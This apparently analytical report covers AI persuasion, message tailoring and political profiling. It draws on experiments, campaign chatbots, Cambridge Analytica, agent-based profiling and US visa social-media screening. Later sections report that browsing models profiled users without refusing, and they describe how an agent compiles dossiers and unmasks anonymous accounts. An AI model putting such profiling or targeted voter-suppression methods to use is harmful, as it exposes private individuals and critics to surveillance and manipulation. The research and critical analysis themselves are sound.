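Tailoring a message can also make it less persuasive. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 407 people in the UK read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for some participants it said it would explain them based on the participant's background, and used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.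 For some, it also added praise and emojis.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring with a neutral tone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Praise and emojis without tailoring reduced persuasiveness by about as much, while the assistant that combined all three was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither tailoring nor tone had a detectable effect on people's decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

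This experiment is better evidence about clumsy tailoring than about the effect of knowing a person's views. The assistant openly mentioned the participant's background, which most campaigns would avoid, and an analogy from gardening gives no information about whether a flood barrier needs a larger budget. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and once the researchers accounted for length and readability, tailoring no longer had a significant effect. But many commercial chatbots now adapt their answers to information they have stored about a user, and this may not make them more persuasive.

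### When the profile is wrong

Participants in most of these experiments supplied the information about themselves, so it was largely correct. A campaign that infers people's views from their posts will get some of them wrong, and the GPT-4 experiment gives an idea of how much this could weaken its messages. Wrongly tailored messages moved opinion by 3.12 points, half as much as generic ones. Only the difference between these two was statistically significant among the three differences between the overall averages.

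*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), a more recent study of charity appeals, shows that the harm from a mismatched message depends on what one measures. American participants read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. People had written half of the posts and GPT-4.5 the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite traits. In the last case, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants rated the posts, could like or dislike them, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

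In both experiments, the posts by GPT-4.5 raised somewhat more money than those by human writers. The second experiment, with 642 participants, gave these results for tailoring:

| | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness, AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Average reaction, AI posts (-1 for dislike, 1 for like) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Share of the bonus donated, all posts | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

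Correctly tailored posts got barely better ratings and reactions than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts did clearly worse. In an experiment without generic messages, such as the one on openness, this pattern would look like a benefit of tailoring. However, correctly tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised about as much as generic ones. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. Wrongly tailored posts raised the least, but separate comparisons with generic posts did not show a significant difference.

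Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals if they don't trust their data. The ratings support this advice better than the donations do. The test was also unusually harsh because the wrong profiles were wrong about nearly everything. A model that predicts Ruth's party incorrectly may still be right about her age and her church. Wrong tailoring also had no significant effect on the ratings of posts by human writers, perhaps because these writers used the profile less than GPT-4.5 did.

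A simple sum shows how the accuracy of a prediction affects the value of tailoring. Let $g$ be the gain over a generic message when the profile is correct, $l$ the loss when it is wrong, and $p$ the share of profiles that are correct. The average gain per person is

$$p \times g - (1 - p) \times l$$

and it is positive only if $p$ is greater than $l / (g + l)$.

For illustration, take a gain of 0.4 points, about what the large UK experiments found. In the GPT-4 experiment, wrongly tailored messages did 1.7 points worse than correctly tailored ones. If a correctly tailored message is 0.4 points better than a generic one, a wrongly tailored message would then be 1.3 points worse. These numbers come from different countries, models and types of message, and the gap of 1.7 points was not itself statistically significant, so the results are only an example:

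| Correct profiles | Calculation | Average gain over a generic message |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.3 | −0.28 points |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.3 | −0.11 points |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.3 | +0.06 points |
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1.3 | +0.23 points |

Tailoring breaks even here at about 76% correct profiles, close to GPT-4o's accuracy when it guessed the parties of willing partisans from their everyday Reddit comments. The break-even point depends heavily on how much a wrong profile loses. If it loses no more than a correct one gains, 50% is enough. If it loses 3.1 points, the full gap between generic and wrongly tailored messages in the GPT-4 experiment, the campaign needs about 89%. If correct tailoring is no better than a generic message, as in that experiment, no level of accuracy makes it worthwhile.

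A sensible campaign would tailor messages only for the people it is surest about and send everyone else the generic version. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 people, with profiles that are 90% reliable for 300 of them. Those 300 would move by an extra 0.23 points on average, or 0.07 points across the whole list. This approach avoids most of the harm from wrong profiles but leaves very little gain to justify the profiling.

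### From opinions to actions

Campaigns ultimately care about what people do, but nearly all of the experiments above measured opinions or ratings. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly. Recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, talked with 14,779 UK adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

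The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had discussed something nonpolitical with a model. Participants also gave more money to the organisations. The researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort, so a campaign shouldn't expect the same results from people who aren't paid or for more demanding actions. But the effects are at least as large as those many earlier experiments found for other methods, including face-to-face canvassing.

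The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, which included appealing to emotions and helping people plan what they would do, had an effect of 23.7 points on signatures.

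This makes it risky to draw conclusions about behaviour from the finding that tailoring adds 0.43 points to a change of opinion. The petition experiments do not show whether tailoring affects behaviour, because they compared persuasion strategies rather than tailored and generic messages. In the charity study, correct tailoring made no difference to how persuasive people found GPT-4.5's posts, but it raised more money in one of the two experiments. Tailoring may affect actions more than opinions, though the test was weak because only ten cents was at stake and it was not the participants' own money.

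The petition experiments suggest another use for predictions about individuals, which is finding supporters to ask for signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but they increased signatures mainly among people who already had. If the same holds for rent limits, the tenants' group doesn't need to persuade Ruth if it knows she already agrees. It can send her the same request to sign that it sends every other supporter.

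## What do campaigns gain from such predictions?

Campaigns can use predictions to choose whom to contact when they can't contact everybody. They look for supporters who might stay at home, people who might give money and undecided voters, and they decide which issue to raise with whom. Some people have also tried to stop voters from turning out.

### Ten thousand contacts

Suppose a campaign can contact 10,000 of the 100,000 voters in a district. Half of the 100,000 support its candidate and half support the opponent. If the campaign picks names at random, it reaches about 5,000 supporters.

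Suppose a campaign wants to reach its supporters among 100,000 voters, half of whom support it. If it contacts 10,000 voters at random, it reaches about 5,000 supporters. Now suppose it has a predictor that correctly classifies 80% of the people on each side. The predictor correctly labels 40,000 supporters and mislabels 10,000 opponents as supporters. If the campaign picks its 10,000 contacts at random from these 50,000 people, it reaches about 8,000 supporters, 60% more than without the predictor.

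The gain in fundraising is simple to calculate because opponents usually ignore requests for money. If 2% of supporters give $20 each, random contacts bring in $2,000 and the predictor's list brings in $3,200. The predictor is worth buying if it costs less than the $1,200 difference.

Mistakes are more expensive when the campaign wants to raise turnout, since an opponent who gets a reminder may go and vote for the other candidate. Reminders have small effects. In Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*, an organisation that sends letters encouraging people to vote reports that one set of letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points. If reminders work equally well on both sides, the invented campaign gets these results:

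| How the campaign picks 10,000 people | Supporters reached | Opponents reached | Net gain in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Predictor that is right 80% of the time | 8,000 | 2,000 | 36 |
| Predictor that is right 90% of the time | 9,000 | 1,000 | 48 |

In an evenly divided district, reminding random people to vote produces 60 extra votes, but 30 of them go to the opponent. A campaign that can't tell its supporters from its opponents gains no net votes from these reminders, so even a mediocre predictor makes a real difference.

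Thirty-six votes is still very few for 10,000 letters. To do better, the campaign also needs to know who is likely to vote without a reminder. Vote Forward sent another set of letters to people whose turnout was 69% without them, and measured an effect of only 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The letters that raised turnout by 0.6 points went to people whose turnout was 33%. These were separate programmes, so differences between the voters may not explain the whole gap, but Vote Forward says that, as a rule of thumb, effects shrink as ordinary turnout rises. If Ruth votes in every election, correctly predicting her party doesn't help the campaign gain votes by reminding people to vote.

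The campaign in the example needs only a fifth of the names on the predictor's list, so it can start with those that have the highest confidence ratings. Its results then depend on the predictor's accuracy among those 10,000 people, which may be much higher than 80%. In the Reddit and Debate.org tests, GPT-4o's confidence ratings were informative enough to select people this way, at least among committed partisans.

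Predictions are less valuable when contacting people is cheap. A campaign that can afford to text all 100,000 people doesn't need predictions to find donors, though it still needs them to avoid reminding people who oppose it to vote. Predictions are most useful for door-to-door visits and phone calls by volunteers, which take time.

### Undecided voters, issues and opponents

Undecided voters are harder to find because there are fewer of them. If 10,000 of 100,000 voters are undecided and a method classifies 80% of both groups correctly, it flags 8,000 undecided voters along with 18,000 people who have already decided. If the campaign contacts 10,000 of the people flagged, about 3,100 will be undecided, compared with about 1,000 if it chose people at random. More than two thirds of the contacts would still go to people who have already decided.

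Even 80% is optimistic for this task, given how badly the Twitter classifiers did on moderates. Having moderate views is also different from being undecided. Someone with strong opinions can be torn between two candidates, and posts from three years ago won't show that.

To choose an issue for each voter, a campaign needs approval prediction or some other estimate of what that person cares about. Government Technology describes an app that Kloiber, a Democratic congressional candidate, developed with a friend. Their software looked voters up online, and they gave the app anonymised results. The app then adapted a letter in Kloiber's voice so that it began with the points the app predicted the recipient would care about most. Because this approach starts from a voter's name, the campaign doesn't have to connect an anonymous forum user to an address, but the search can easily pick up information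 about somebody else with the same name.

If the cost of living is the main concern of 60% of voters, a campaign that raises it with everyone is right 60% of the time. Choosing each voter's issue with a predictor that is right 55% of the time would make the campaign worse. Tappin and colleagues also gained less from choosing the issue than from choosing the advertisement.

Identifying likely supporters also identifies likely opponents, whom someone could try to discourage from voting. A message that lowered turnout by 0.6 percentage points among 8,000 opponents and 2,000 misclassified supporters would produce a net gain of 36 votes, the same as for reminders. The 0.6 is an assumption, because there is no comparable measurement of how well such messages work. The misclassified supporters would also be likely to complain publicly.

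People have tried to discourage voting without predicting each person's views. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes automated calls in 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire residents to skip the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded by making calls with AI-generated voices illegal. A predictor would let someone send such a message only to the people it was meant to deter, so fewer outsiders would notice it.

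### What campaigns already know

Picking names at random is too weak a baseline for judging these predictions, because most American campaigns can use voter files. These files list registered voters' names, addresses and which elections they voted in, but not how they voted. Many states also record the party a voter registers with. Companies combine these files with consumer data and sell the result.

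A letter to Parliament from the ICO (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office that enforces British data protection law, gives an idea of the scale. It lists data that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held on Americans in September 2015:

| Type of data | People covered | Items per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | about 500 |
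| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook Likes | 30 million | 570 |

The company also held 14.6 million comments from members of a conservative group, spread over 31 million users. That is less than one comment for every two users, far too few to profile most of them from their writing.

Where voters register by party, text adds little to the search for supporters. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 voters in the example have registered with one of the two parties, half with each, and 95% of them support their own party's candidate. The campaign then has a list of 30,000 likely supporters, three times as many as it can contact. A model that reads forum posts and is right 80% of the time would help only after the campaign had worked through that list and turned to the 40,000 voters without a party.

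Predicting views from text could be more useful for those 40,000 voters, and in places without party registration, such as Wisconsin and Britain. Campaigns there can still use neighbourhood results, past canvassing and consumer data, so a model's predictions need to improve on those, too. The model also needs text written by each voter. If the campaign can match public posts to one in twenty of the 40,000 voters, it gets predictions for only 2,000 people.

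Text has a clearer advantage on particular issues. A voter file may show that Ruth is a registered Republican who votes in most elections, and consumer data may show that she owns a truck and rents her home. Neither shows that she was furious when her landlord raised the rent twice in a year. The political scientist Tesler, quoted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), says that microtargeting has had flaws but that AI might help campaigns work out what voters care about. If it does, Tesler expects the benefit to be in getting people to vote.

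### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica tried to add personal data from social media to voter files on a large scale. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people in total. In June 2014, Kogan's company signed a contract to sell data from the app, or predictions based on it, to SCL Elections, which operated mainly under the Cambridge Analytica brand.

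The company matched data on about 30 million American voters to its existing files by name, date of birth and location. It could then attach predicted personality traits to a person's address, voter ID and voting record. It also used machine learning to score people on partisanship and other characteristics, basing some scores on Likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". The scores identified groups of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertisements.

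ICO investigators examined 700 terabytes of data and tried to reconstruct the company's methods. They found mostly well-known techniques from freely available software and nothing they regarded as proprietary technology. The models had some success with the people whose data the company had used to build them, but the ICO concluded that their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about its leaders' public claims. The company had advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration.

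The ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It also found that the data couldn't have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because the data Kogan shared with the company was about American voters. The investigation examined how personal data was handled and did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. But a large effect is unlikely, because the predictions were not very accurate, voter files already contained much of the same information, and matching advertisements to personality has small effects.

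Cambridge Analytica needed thousands of quiz-takers to develop its predictions. A language model can make predictions without them, but a campaign would still need access to people's data. Cambridge Analytica depended on a Facebook feature that let an app collect information about its users' friends, and Facebook announced restrictions on this in April 2014.

### A field test on Meta

Campaigns that advertise on social media don't fully control who sees their messages. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, predicts which users are likely to respond to an advertisement and shows it to them. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested how advertisements written by language models perform under these conditions.

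Three models wrote advertisements for articles in *The Guardian*, some for a broad audience and others for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The models tailored the advertisements in three ways, by adapting the tone and language, adding themes likely to interest the group, or emphasising suitable details from the article. The researchers chose the best advertisements for one article and ran a separate test for each group in the UK. They compared the likes, shares, comments and saves for the three tailored versions with those for the general version and for a picture without text.

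None of the three kinds of tailoring reliably increased engagement. Among women, 25% to 27% of those reached responded to the tailored versions, which is more than the 21% who responded to the general one but about the same as the 26% who responded to the picture alone. Among people over 55, adapting the tone and language significantly reduced engagement. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points.

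Meta's testing tool also falls short of a true randomised trial. It shows each version of an ad to a separate group of users, but within each group Meta still picks the people it expects to respond. A version may do well because it is more appealing or because Meta showed it to more responsive people. The results therefore help an advertiser predict how an ad will perform on Meta, but are weaker evidence of how tailoring affects a reader.

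In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues removed all targeting instructions and looked at who received each advertisement. The results for tailored text, compared with the picture alone, were as follows:

| Text written for | Share measured | Picture only | Adapted language | Added themes | Emphasised details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
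| Ages 18–24 | Ages 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Ages 55 and over | Ages 55 and over | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

Changing only the wording shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8 percentage points. But two of the three versions written for older people reached a smaller share of them, apparently because Meta's system predicted that this audience would have little interest in the article and the new text made the mismatch worse.

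The article was about travel, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about politics. Age and gender are also much easier to signal in a sentence than an opinion on rent limits. But El Fraihi and colleagues cite earlier audits in which Meta skewed the delivery of advertisements by political leaning even though the advertisers had not asked for it. A campaign could benefit from such a skew without holding a profile of anyone, because Meta makes the predictions. Advertisements that appeal to likely supporters may reach more of them, but Meta's system may make it harder for a campaign to reach the other side.

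### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can also find out what voters think by asking them, and in 2026 many American campaigns had language models do this by text message. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, NPR, July 2026) reports that one provider, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was about halfway to its target of more than 100. Republicans adopted the technology sooner, but Democrats used it too. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, October 2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use a chatbot so that more voters would feel listened to.

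Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that campaigns give Convos the candidate's biography, policies and events, which its chatbot uses to answer questions. According to a Republican strategist whom Javaid interviewed, a human almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos advises campaigns to keep that text short and end it with a question. It also encourages them to disclose that an AI is answering, which North Dakota and California require in the first message.

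Suppose Ruth gets one of these texts and asks what the candidate would do about rent. She has now told the campaign, in her own words, what concerns her. Her reply is more recent than her old forum posts and deals more directly with the issue, and the campaign doesn't have to work out who wrote it because it can already connect her phone number to her name. The systems that predicted approval most accurately relied on this kind of statement.

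One way campaigns use the replies is to learn about voters in general. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, similar to what a campaign would learn from a poll or focus group. The campaign can then change its message for everyone without keeping a profile of Ruth.

Other systems record what each individual said. Subtext, a texting company, sells a chatbot called IONCandidate with its partner aKillion. Subtext says the system adds every exchange to the individual's voter file and uses the conversations, rather than demographic data, to divide voters into audiences. After Ruth's question, the system could put her in an audience of people who care about housing, and she could receive messages about rent for the rest of the campaign. A voter who asks about abortion or a family member's immigration status may reveal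 something much more sensitive without realising that the campaign will store it.

Higher Ground Labs, an investor in progressive campaign technology, reports in *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) that canvassing programmes now use AI to analyse conversations with voters and improve their choice of whom to persuade. One congressional campaign connected its database to Claude so that any staff member could ask questions about the latest field data in plain language.

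Most people don't reply, though. In Wisconsin, a group supporting Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 1%. Vector Political, another provider, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Those who reply are probably unusually interested in politics or unusually annoyed, so their concerns may differ from other voters'.

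Taylor won easily, but the result doesn't show whether the texts helped. In the UK experiments, conversations with a chatbot moved paid participants by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Even if the 10,000 people in Wisconsin had all moved that far, the average effect across everyone who received a text would have been less than 0.1 points. The conversations may still be worthwhile, because they cost little and the campaign can use the information afterwards.

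The providers' own figures need some caution. Subtext reports that one campaign sent nearly 71,000 texts, that 2% of recipients responded, and that nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions. But 2% of 71,000 is about 1,400 people, and 14% of those would be nearly 200 donors. If 115 is correct, about 8% of respondents gave money. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how many would have donated after an ordinary text.

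The head of Peerly, a company that helps volunteers send texts, told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and a Democratic digital strategist said that AI shouldn't be used to rescue a channel people already hate. Others worry that a chatbot could give false information in the candidate's voice. Supporters of chatbots point out that voters can get an answer within seconds, at any hour and in their own language, which few campaigns could offer with volunteers.

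A campaign could measure the texts' effect on turnout fairly easily. It would send no texts to a random tenth of its list, then use the updated voter file after the election to compare the share of each group that voted. To find out whether the chatbot's profiles are useful, it would need another random group that received the same number of later messages, on issues chosen without using anyone's replies.

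## What could such predictions do in the hands of a state?

A government may want to predict people's politics in order to identify its critics, and it can act on the predictions by refusing a visa, opening an investigation or warning an employer. The person can't ignore the result, and may never learn that a prediction played a part in it. When a campaign misjudges a voter's views, by contrast, it wastes a message and she loses a few seconds deleting it.

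A campaign also suffers from its own mistakes, since letters to the wrong people win no votes. But if a security agency wrongly labels Ruth an extremist, she is the one harmed. A correct label can harm her just as much if all she has done is hold a lawful opinion that the government dislikes. More accurate predictions would therefore mislabel fewer bystanders but expose more of the government's critics.

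Governments can also link posts to people in cases where a campaign cannot. The invented campaign collected posts by 1,000 forum users but could match only 400 of those users to accounts it could reach. A state can order a website to hand over a user's details, or require people to give officials access to their accounts before they receive something they need.

### Cheaper collection

Until recently, anyone who wanted to profile a stranger had to find the person's accounts, download the posts and feed them to a program. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can browse the web would do all of this when given only a username on X. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and a small Llama model with a browser all attempted it without refusing.

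The larger of two tests included 1,384 people who had shared their usernames in a 2018 survey and still had the same accounts. The survey's respondents came mainly from Britain, North America and southern Europe. Participants had rated themselves on a five-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and the researchers merged the three middle answers into "moderate".

| Correct answers | GPT-4o | o3 |
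|---|---|---|
| Gender (two options) | 78% | 79% |
| Age (four options) | 72% | 90% |
| Socioeconomic status (three options) | 88% | 65% |
| Political orientation (three options) | 59% | 42% |

Politics was the hardest of the four to predict. Alizadeh and colleagues compare the results with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. But the merged middle group was probably by far the largest, so answering "moderate" for everyone might have beaten both models. GPT-4o's 59% was its best result from six versions of the request. When the researchers gave it a link to the profile instead of the username, it scored 34%. But the survey answers were about seven years old, so some predictions counted as wrong may have been right about people who had since changed their minds.

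The models also predicted a political orientation for accounts with almost no visible content. For a second test, Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 artificial accounts, and X suspended 21 of them, leaving little more than a name and a profile picture visible. With two options to choose from, GPT-4o and o3 were right about half the time on the surviving accounts, no better than guessing, and their accuracy on the suspended accounts was not significantly different. An official who receives a one-word answer can't tell how much of the account's content the model had to work with.

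*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IcebergExplorer, an agent that can profile a person without a username, starting from their full name and their employer or university. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps on its own. The model writes search queries, rates each result for relevance and novelty, reads the promising pages, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in a file about the person. It then looks for gaps in the file and writes new queries to fill them, for up to five rounds.

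The researchers first tried it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and compared it with three doctoral students doing the same job by hand:

| | Facts per person | Facts that were correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

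A profile by Gemini cost less than $3. (The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but Gemini took 21 minutes.) At that price, profiling a million people would cost less than $3 million, and a thousand copies of the agent running at once would finish in about two weeks. The students would need about 170 years of full-time work to profile as many people, and would find far fewer facts.

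Academics leave unusually many public records, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

Neither test scored political views separately. In the nearest category, which covers personality traits, values and beliefs, Gemini was right about the computer scientists 98% of the time, GPT-4o every time, and GPT-4.1 only 21% of the time. An agency using GPT-4.1 could have compiled files that were mostly right about people's degrees and publications but mostly wrong about what they believed, and the correct parts would have made the rest look credible. These percentages cover only the facts that the agent found, so they don't show how many people's beliefs it missed.

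An agent that combines sources can also unmask anonymous accounts. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name blacked out and mentions that it is their first paper. The site displays the writer's region, another post mentions food near campus, and the conference publishes its list of authors and their universities. Together, these details can identify a single person. In a small town, Ruth's posts about an old pickup, a church food bank and two rent increases in a year might identify her just as well.

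Phones contain material that people never post. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, had 465 Americans install an app and give it access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos. The app picked ten photos likely to be revealing, for instance by favouring screenshots and folders with names such as "private". Two freely available Llama models then produced five statements about each person in under three minutes. Participants rated 49% of the statements accurate, 17% somewhat accurate and 31% inaccurate.

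These figures cover all topics, and only 56 of about 2,300 statements concerned politics. Some of the 56 relied on strong evidence. One participant's contacts included a "Precinct Chair" and an organisation called "Democratic Poll Greeting", and the model correctly concluded that the person was probably involved in local Democratic politics. In other cases, a model assumed that people shared the politics of their neighbourhood. One participant objected that the region was Democratic but that they had nothing to do with the party.

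Almost a quarter of the statements were about the user "or someone close to them". A friend who has never installed the app can therefore end up in a file because of an entry in someone else's address book.

A government may be able to get such data without inspecting phones. Radway and colleagues describe the trade in data from apps and give the example of Gravy Analytics, which the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned in 2024 for selling location data without users' consent. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to places of worship.

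### The arithmetic of small groups

American party labels divide people into two groups of similar size. A government looking for its critics often seeks a much smaller group, such as the supporters of a banned movement. When the group is that small, most of the people the government flags may not belong to it.

Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a million belong to such a group, and a tool finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. GPT-4o did roughly this well on the everyday Reddit comments of willing partisans. The tool would flag 8,000 members, but also 198,000 of the 990,000 people who don't belong. Of the 206,000 people flagged, 3.9% would be members.

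In general, the share of flagged people who belong to the group is

$$\frac{s \times b}{s \times b + f \times (1 - b)}$$

where $b$ is the group's share of the population, $s$ is the share of members that the tool finds, and $f$ is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags.

| Members per million | Members found | Others wrongly flagged | People on the list | Share who belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
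| 10,000 | 80% | 20% | 206,000 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% | 108,000 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 19,800 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 20% | 260,000 | 31% |
| 500,000 | 80% | 20% | 500,000 | 80% |

When a tool is "80% accurate", a person on its list has an 80% chance of belonging to the group only if half the population belongs, as in the last row. An official who hears the accuracy figure may assume the chance is 80% whatever the group's size. If 1% of the population belongs, even a tool that is right about 99% of both members and non-members produces a list on which half the people are there by mistake. No test of political inference from everyday writing has come close to that accuracy.

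When a group is small, reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged people who belong to it far more than finding additional members does. If the first tool found all 10,000 members but still flagged 20% of everyone else, that share would rise only from 3.9% to 4.8%. If it still found 80% of members but wrongly flagged just 1% of everyone else, the share would rise to 45%.

The problem is worst when security agencies search for the people they have the most reason to find. If ten people in a million are planning violence, the first tool flags eight of them along with about 200,000 others, so only about one in 25,000 people flagged is planning violence.

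### Why an inaccurate tool may still appeal

An agency may accept a list on which 96% of the people are wrongly flagged if it uses the list only to decide whose file to read first. A randomly chosen person has a 1% chance of belonging to the group and a flagged person has a 3.9% chance, so staff who read only the flagged files find almost four times as many members per hour as they would by reading files at random.

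A state could get a more accurate list by flagging only the people with the highest scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width among members and non-members, a cutoff that wrongly flags only 1% of non-members would still find 26% of members. The list would then have 12,500 names, and about one in five would belong to the group. A campaign that can't afford to mail everyone on its list picks the most likely supporters for the same reason.

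Human reviewers who check the list for errors also make mistakes. Suppose they check all 206,000 people on the original list and judge 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly. They would confirm 7,200 members and 19,800 non-members, so almost three quarters of the confirmed cases would be wrong. The real result could be worse, because a reviewer who knows that a program has flagged someone may be more inclined to read an ambiguous post as a sign of membership.

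A government that mainly wants to frighten people needs even less accuracy. It can announce that it is reading everyone's posts and punish a few people publicly, and many others will keep quiet without knowing whether the software works. Wrongful punishments might add to the effect by suggesting that nobody is safe.

### Screening of foreigners in the United States

The US State Department has openly expanded its review of foreigners' social media since 2025. According to the University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*, guidance from June 2025 directs consular officers to check social media, search results and press coverage for information about applicants, including students and exchange visitors. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) extended the review to religious workers, fiancés of Americans and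 several other groups from March 30. The review already covered skilled workers on H-1B visas.

The State Department next planned to review the social media of foreign journalists. Lewis (2026), in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, reported in August that a conservative news site had seen an internal memo about the plan. The department declined to confirm the details at the time, although its official X account shared the article. In September, it confirmed that the review would cover journalists, as well as Canadian and Mexican professionals, from October 1. It told all these applicants to set their social media profiles to "public" or "open".

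The department gives national security as its reason for the checks. *US expands social media checks for visas* (IANS, 2026) quotes it as saying that it uses every available source to identify people who may be inadmissible, including those who threaten national security or public safety, and that it regards a visa as a privilege. IANS notes that the announcement did not explain how officials would evaluate posts or which posts could affect a decision. The article doesn't mention AI, so the programme is evidence that a state is collecting people's posts, but not that it is predicting their politics.

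Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) describes "Catch and Revoke", a programme that included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Senior officials said they were looking for sympathy with Hamas or other designated terrorist groups after the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. A post that appeared to endorse the attack could be grounds for revoking a visa. The officials also planned to check arrest records, news reports about demonstrations and lawsuits by Jewish students, so posts were only one source of names.

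The officials relied on a 1952 law that allows the secretary of state to revoke the visas of foreigners considered a threat. They also said they had found no visas revoked after arrests or suspensions among 100,000 student records, and concluded that the previous administration had ignored the problem. One official told Axios that it would be "negligent" for the department to ignore publicly available information. Abed Ayoub, head of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, replied that the government was policing speech with faulty technology. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objects that the government is targeting students for speech it disfavours, and says the full scope of the programme remains unclear.

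"AI-assisted" could refer to three different methods. A keyword search finds every post containing "Hamas", whether the writer praises the group, condemns it or shares a news report. A text classifier is meant to tell these apart. Political inference estimates a person's views from posts that don't state them, as Lee and colleagues did with conversations about cars and music.

The officials' description fits the second method best, since they spoke of posts that appear to endorse an attack. Whether a post endorses an attack is a judgement about what somebody wrote, and a human reader can check it. The officials' account doesn't establish that the software infers hidden political views, and it doesn't rule out a simple keyword search.

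Classifying posts is easier than inferring views, but small error rates add up when a program reads a whole account and a single post can cost someone a visa. Suppose it misjudges 2% of harmless posts, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one of a student's 100 harmless posts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

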